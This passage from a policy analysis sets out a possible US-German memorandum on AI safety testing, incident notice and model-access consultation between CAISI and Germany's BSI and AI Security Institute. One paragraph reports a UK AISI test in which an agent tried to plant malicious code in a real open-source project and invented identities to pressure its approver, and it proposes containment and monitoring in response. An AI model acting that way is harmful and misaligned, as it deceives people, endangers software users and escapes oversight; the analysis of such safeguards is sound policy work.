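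Germany's most valuable contribution would probably be its knowledge of industrial equipment. Zinn (2026) describes the BSI as the technical hub of the country's cyber defence, and the agency can reach the manufacturers and operators of the machines that an attacker would target. Siemens controllers run plants in both countries, so a flaw that the BSI finds in one may also affect American plants.

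Germany has no frontier model to offer for testing. In 2024, Aleph Alpha, long the country's best-known developer of language models, stopped trying to compete with the largest American ones. German industry relies heavily on American models. Pralle and colleagues add that, until the institute is fully built up, Germany's ability to anticipate the risks will depend substantially on what foreign institutes choose to share.

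### What Berlin wants

According to UA.News, Wildberger told other EU ministers on 1 December that he wants Europe to catch up in frontier models. He had argued in Washington that Europe must become stronger to be a credible partner to the United States. Germany and France plan to support European frontier AI with computing power, skilled staff, research and investment. In the Bundesregierung's *Schlussfolgerungen des 26. Deutsch-Französischen Ministerrats* (2026), they say this should significantly reduce dependence on non-European suppliers. But their definition of digital sovereignty includes open markets and cooperation with trusted international partners, so an agreement with Washington would not contradict it.

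Germany also wants international oversight. After the agent incidents of the summer, Wildberger called for a global AI authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency and for mandatory incident reports, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). He conceded that this would work only if both the United States and China took part. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) reports that in mid-September a German government spokesman favoured solutions within the G7.

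The US administration has little interest in either. Michael Kratsios said in February that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), and the administration blocked France's plan for a G7 group in the autumn. A technical agreement between two countries would achieve much less than Wildberger wants, but American officials could sign it without accepting an international regulator.

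American negotiators would probably ask for something commercial in return. The American AI Exports Program is meant to offer foreign buyers complete packages of AI technology from US-led groups of companies. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the program could become a significant part of how Washington deals with other countries on AI. A promise to buy such packages would conflict with Germany's plan to reduce its dependence and would expose the safety work to trade disputes. German negotiators would do better to offer test results and expertise.

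### An illustrative draft in five clauses

The draft below is an illustration, not a proposal by either government, of a non-binding memorandum between the US Commerce Department and Germany's digital and interior ministries. The Commerce Secretary could sign for CAISI and the export-control bureau, BIS, since both belong to the Commerce Department. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to sign the clause on incidents.

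The agreement should refer to "CAISI or its successor", because the centre has changed its name twice since the start of 2025. Germany would also want to include the reservation from its statement with Britain about respecting the AI Office's competences.

| Clause | American body | German body | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cyber testing | CAISI | BSI, for AISI Deutschland | Test tasks, scoring rules and lessons from failed tests |
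| Protected exchange of results | CAISI | AISI Deutschland | Reports on named models, marked with their permitted readers |
| Incident notice | CISA, with CAISI | BSI | Time of the attack, affected systems, traces and a contact |
| Consultation before access is cut | BIS | Digital ministry, advised by the BSI | Advance notice, an unclassified reason and a list of German defenders |
| Staff exchange | CAISI | AISI Deutschland | Two specialists from each side for six months |

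Under the clause on joint cyber testing, CAISI and the BSI would aim to examine two models a year, with each developer's consent. EU law would not prevent this, because participation would be voluntary. The United States would gain realistic tasks based on European industrial controllers, and specialists whom CAISI could hardly afford on its own. The most likely cause of failure is a developer refusing to let the BSI take part. CAISI could reduce that risk by asking for consent when it arranges its own test.

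The two agencies would also need common rules on containment. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes the most serious case from UK AISI's tests in July, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on the person who had to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. A joint test should keep agents off the open internet unless somebody is monitoring them, and the memorandum should say which agency warns the victim if an agent gets out.

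The protected exchange of results would cover only what developers provide voluntarily and what the testers find themselves. It would exclude information that authorities obtain under the AI Act, because of Article 78. German officials can also face prosecution for disclosing business secrets, so each developer would have to approve the recipients in writing. In return for sharing its results, the United States would get German findings on the same models and a promise that Germany would not use American test data to enforce EU rules.

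The promise of confidentiality is the weak point, because a memorandum cannot cancel an agency's legal powers or duties. A developer would have to trust BSI testers not to share its secrets with colleagues who enforce the law. A statute for the institute could provide firmer protection. Until one is passed, the BSI could assign a few testers to the institute full-time and store their files separately.

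Each side would notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system had broken into, or seriously disrupted, a system in the other's country. Germany can point out that the United States has already accepted the principle with a rival. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States wanted to exchange information with China about AI incidents that could endanger national security, according to taz's *China, USA und KI*. The BSI would have to remove personal data from its reports or find a legal basis for sending it, and even internet addresses in an attack log can count as personal data under EU law.

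American investigators would get evidence from German victims while it was still fresh. The clause would most likely fail because the US government would not know about the incident either, since developers have no general federal duty to report one. The BSI should therefore ask the main developers for separate letters promising to notify it directly. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse because they have already signed the Paris declaration, which supports early warnings.

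The consultation clause would give the German digital ministry 48 hours' notice before BIS restricted a model in use in Germany. In an emergency, BIS could act at once and consult afterwards. Germany would keep an up-to-date list of power companies, hospitals and testers that need continued access, so it could request a narrow exception the same day. German law does not prevent the government from receiving such a notice. Berlin would want to share it with the Commission and other EU members, whose companies would lose access too, but BIS would probably want to keep it secret.

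This clause would give the administration a commercial argument, because German companies have less reason to replace American models if they do not expect to lose access to them overnight, which would help the exports programme. Even so, BIS is likely to ignore the clause when it matters most. The June directive did not go through formal review by other American departments, and a non-binding promise to a foreign ministry would be easier to skip than that review.

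Clearances, pay and access could each hinder a staff exchange, even though it looks like the easiest clause to agree on. A German specialist would need a clearance for classified work and would stay on German pay in an expensive American city. If the June directive were repeated, a German guest at CAISI would lose access to the restricted model along with every other foreign national. CAISI's contracts with developers may also keep visitors away from unreleased models, and a specialist who cannot attend the tests will not learn much in six months.

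CAISI would gain experienced staff at little cost. Its instability is another risk. According to the Associated Press, officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. German guests should therefore have a named technical project that could continue if their host left.

### A model arrives 30 days before release

Suppose a US developer gives CAISI a new model 30 days before its release and agrees to let the BSI take part. This hypothetical timetable follows the order of work in the British-American test of o1.

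| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives CAISI access and confirms the BSI's part in the test |
| 1–3 | Four BSI testers get remote access to the model on American servers |
| 4–7 | Both teams run trial tasks and repair faults in their test software |
| 8–17 | CAISI tests the model on simulated office networks, the BSI on a simulated waterworks |
| 18–20 | The teams compare results and repeat the tasks on which they differ |
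| 21 | They present their findings to the developer |
| 22–27 | The developer strengthens its safeguards, and the teams test them again |
| 28–29 | The teams send a restricted report to both governments and agree on a public summary |
| 30 | The developer releases the model, and the agencies publish the summary |

Only ten of the 30 days go to the main tests. If a developer submitted its model ten days before release, three days would remain after the preparations, and CAISI would probably run the tests alone.

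CAISI's ordinary tests are unclassified, so the BSI's testers might not need American approval to see classified information. But if the NSA decided on day 12 that the model was a covered frontier model and added a classified benchmark, CAISI might have to exclude anyone without the right clearance from that part. If a new clearance then took 70 days, it would be ready 52 days after the release. The BSI should therefore have a small group of testers cleared in advance, and the unclassified tasks should be able to continue without the classified ones.

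Hosting is harder because the developer will not want its weights on a server in Bonn, and a German waterworks will not want its network plans on a server in Virginia. Remote access solves only the developer's problem, because the BSI's prompts still travel to the model. The BSI could build a simulated waterworks that contains no real plant's details, but a simulation may miss the faults that make a real plant vulnerable. The two sides need to settle where to host the model and the test data before any model arrives. If they began arguing about this only on day 1 and took eight days longer than planned, the main tests would shrink from ten days to two.

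A late finding would cause the most trouble. Suppose the BSI finds on day 26, while testing the new safeguards, that the model can take over a controller used in real waterworks. The manufacturer needs 45 days to prepare a repair. If the developer releases the model on schedule, attackers could have 41 days to exploit the flaw before the repair is ready. Neither CAISI nor the BSI can order a delay. The AI Office has stronger powers over models on the EU market, but it is not a party to the test, and bringing it in could break the promise not to share the results with regulators.

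Wählisch argues that Germany must decide in advance which authority acts when its institute discovers a serious threat. An agreement could require CAISI, the BSI and the developer to talk within 24 hours, and allow the BSI to warn the controller's manufacturer and operators immediately without naming the model. The developer could then block the dangerous requests until the repair was ready, or release the model to vetted defenders first. If the developer ignored the finding, the governments would at least have warned the people at risk.

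### Germany alone, three countries, or the EU

Germany could make such an agreement by itself, together with France and Britain, or through the EU.

| | Germany alone | Germany, France and Britain | EU as a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, probably months for a memorandum | Slower, because three governments must agree | Slowest, because the Council must approve the text |
| Legal power over developers | Very little | Very little | Can demand information, test models and impose fines |
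| Access to American secrets | Through NATO and intelligence contacts | Britain has the best access but cannot pass secrets on freely | Limited, and national security stays with member states |
| Weight in Washington | A large market, industrial expertise and chip suppliers | Adds UK AISI and France's own AI developers | The largest market, but also the regulator Washington most resents |

Germany should probably start joint testing and incident notice without other European countries, because the work needs few people and neither clause requires a change to EU law. However, Washington could then play European countries off against each other by offering each slightly different terms. Germany could limit this by publishing the unclassified text and letting other countries join later.

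The three-country group would be better at testing than Germany alone, since Britain has the experience and Germany already has statements with both partners. But Liz Kendall has stressed that Britain's work with other "middle powers" should not weaken its ties with the United States, according to Reuters. Britain therefore has reason to join tests but avoid a group that appears to be united against the United States. Joining such a group would risk Britain's early access to models, which its partners do not have.

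The clause on consultation before a ban would gain the most from the EU's weight. A restriction would affect users in all 27 member states, and losing the whole European market would matter much more to American companies than losing Germany. According to the German Marshall Fund, the Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI is also meant to give Europeans structured and secure access to advanced models. But the EU took half a year to join Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership, and a consultation clause would be more contentious. Germany could negotiate a version for its own defenders now and replace it if the EU obtained a better one.

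Anything that changes a developer's duties under the AI Act has to go through the EU, however long it takes. If Germany tried to include recognition of American tests in its own agreement, it would probably lose the Commission's support for the other clauses as well.

### How the answer changes for other countries

France could start testing sooner than Germany because INESIA has existed since early 2025. Mistral could also submit its models to a joint test, which would make the exchange less one-sided than any Germany can offer. But an agreement would be politically difficult, because France's government has criticised the June ban and Pax Silica more sharply than Germany's has, and Washington has just rejected France's G7 plan. It might therefore work better as an arrangement between INESIA and CAISI, without a ceremony or a statement about sovereignty.

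The Netherlands has less to offer as a tester, but its control over export licences for ASML's machines gives it unusual influence. The Dutch government could ask Washington to warn it before restricting a model, and agree in return to warn Washington before changing its licensing policy. The Netherlands is bound by the same EU rules as Germany, and could send its cyber specialists to German or British tests.

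Norway is outside the EU, so it has more freedom to sign agreements. But it adopts much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area and has been preparing to apply the AI Act, so it could not safely promise American developers an exemption. Norway is a NATO member and has watched Russia's northern forces alongside the United States since the Cold War, so it may find it easier than most EU countries to exchange secret warnings. It has little influence on its own and would probably join tests through its partnership with UK AISI. Its cheap hydropower attracts data centres, so an agreement with Washington could also cover protecting American model weights stored there.
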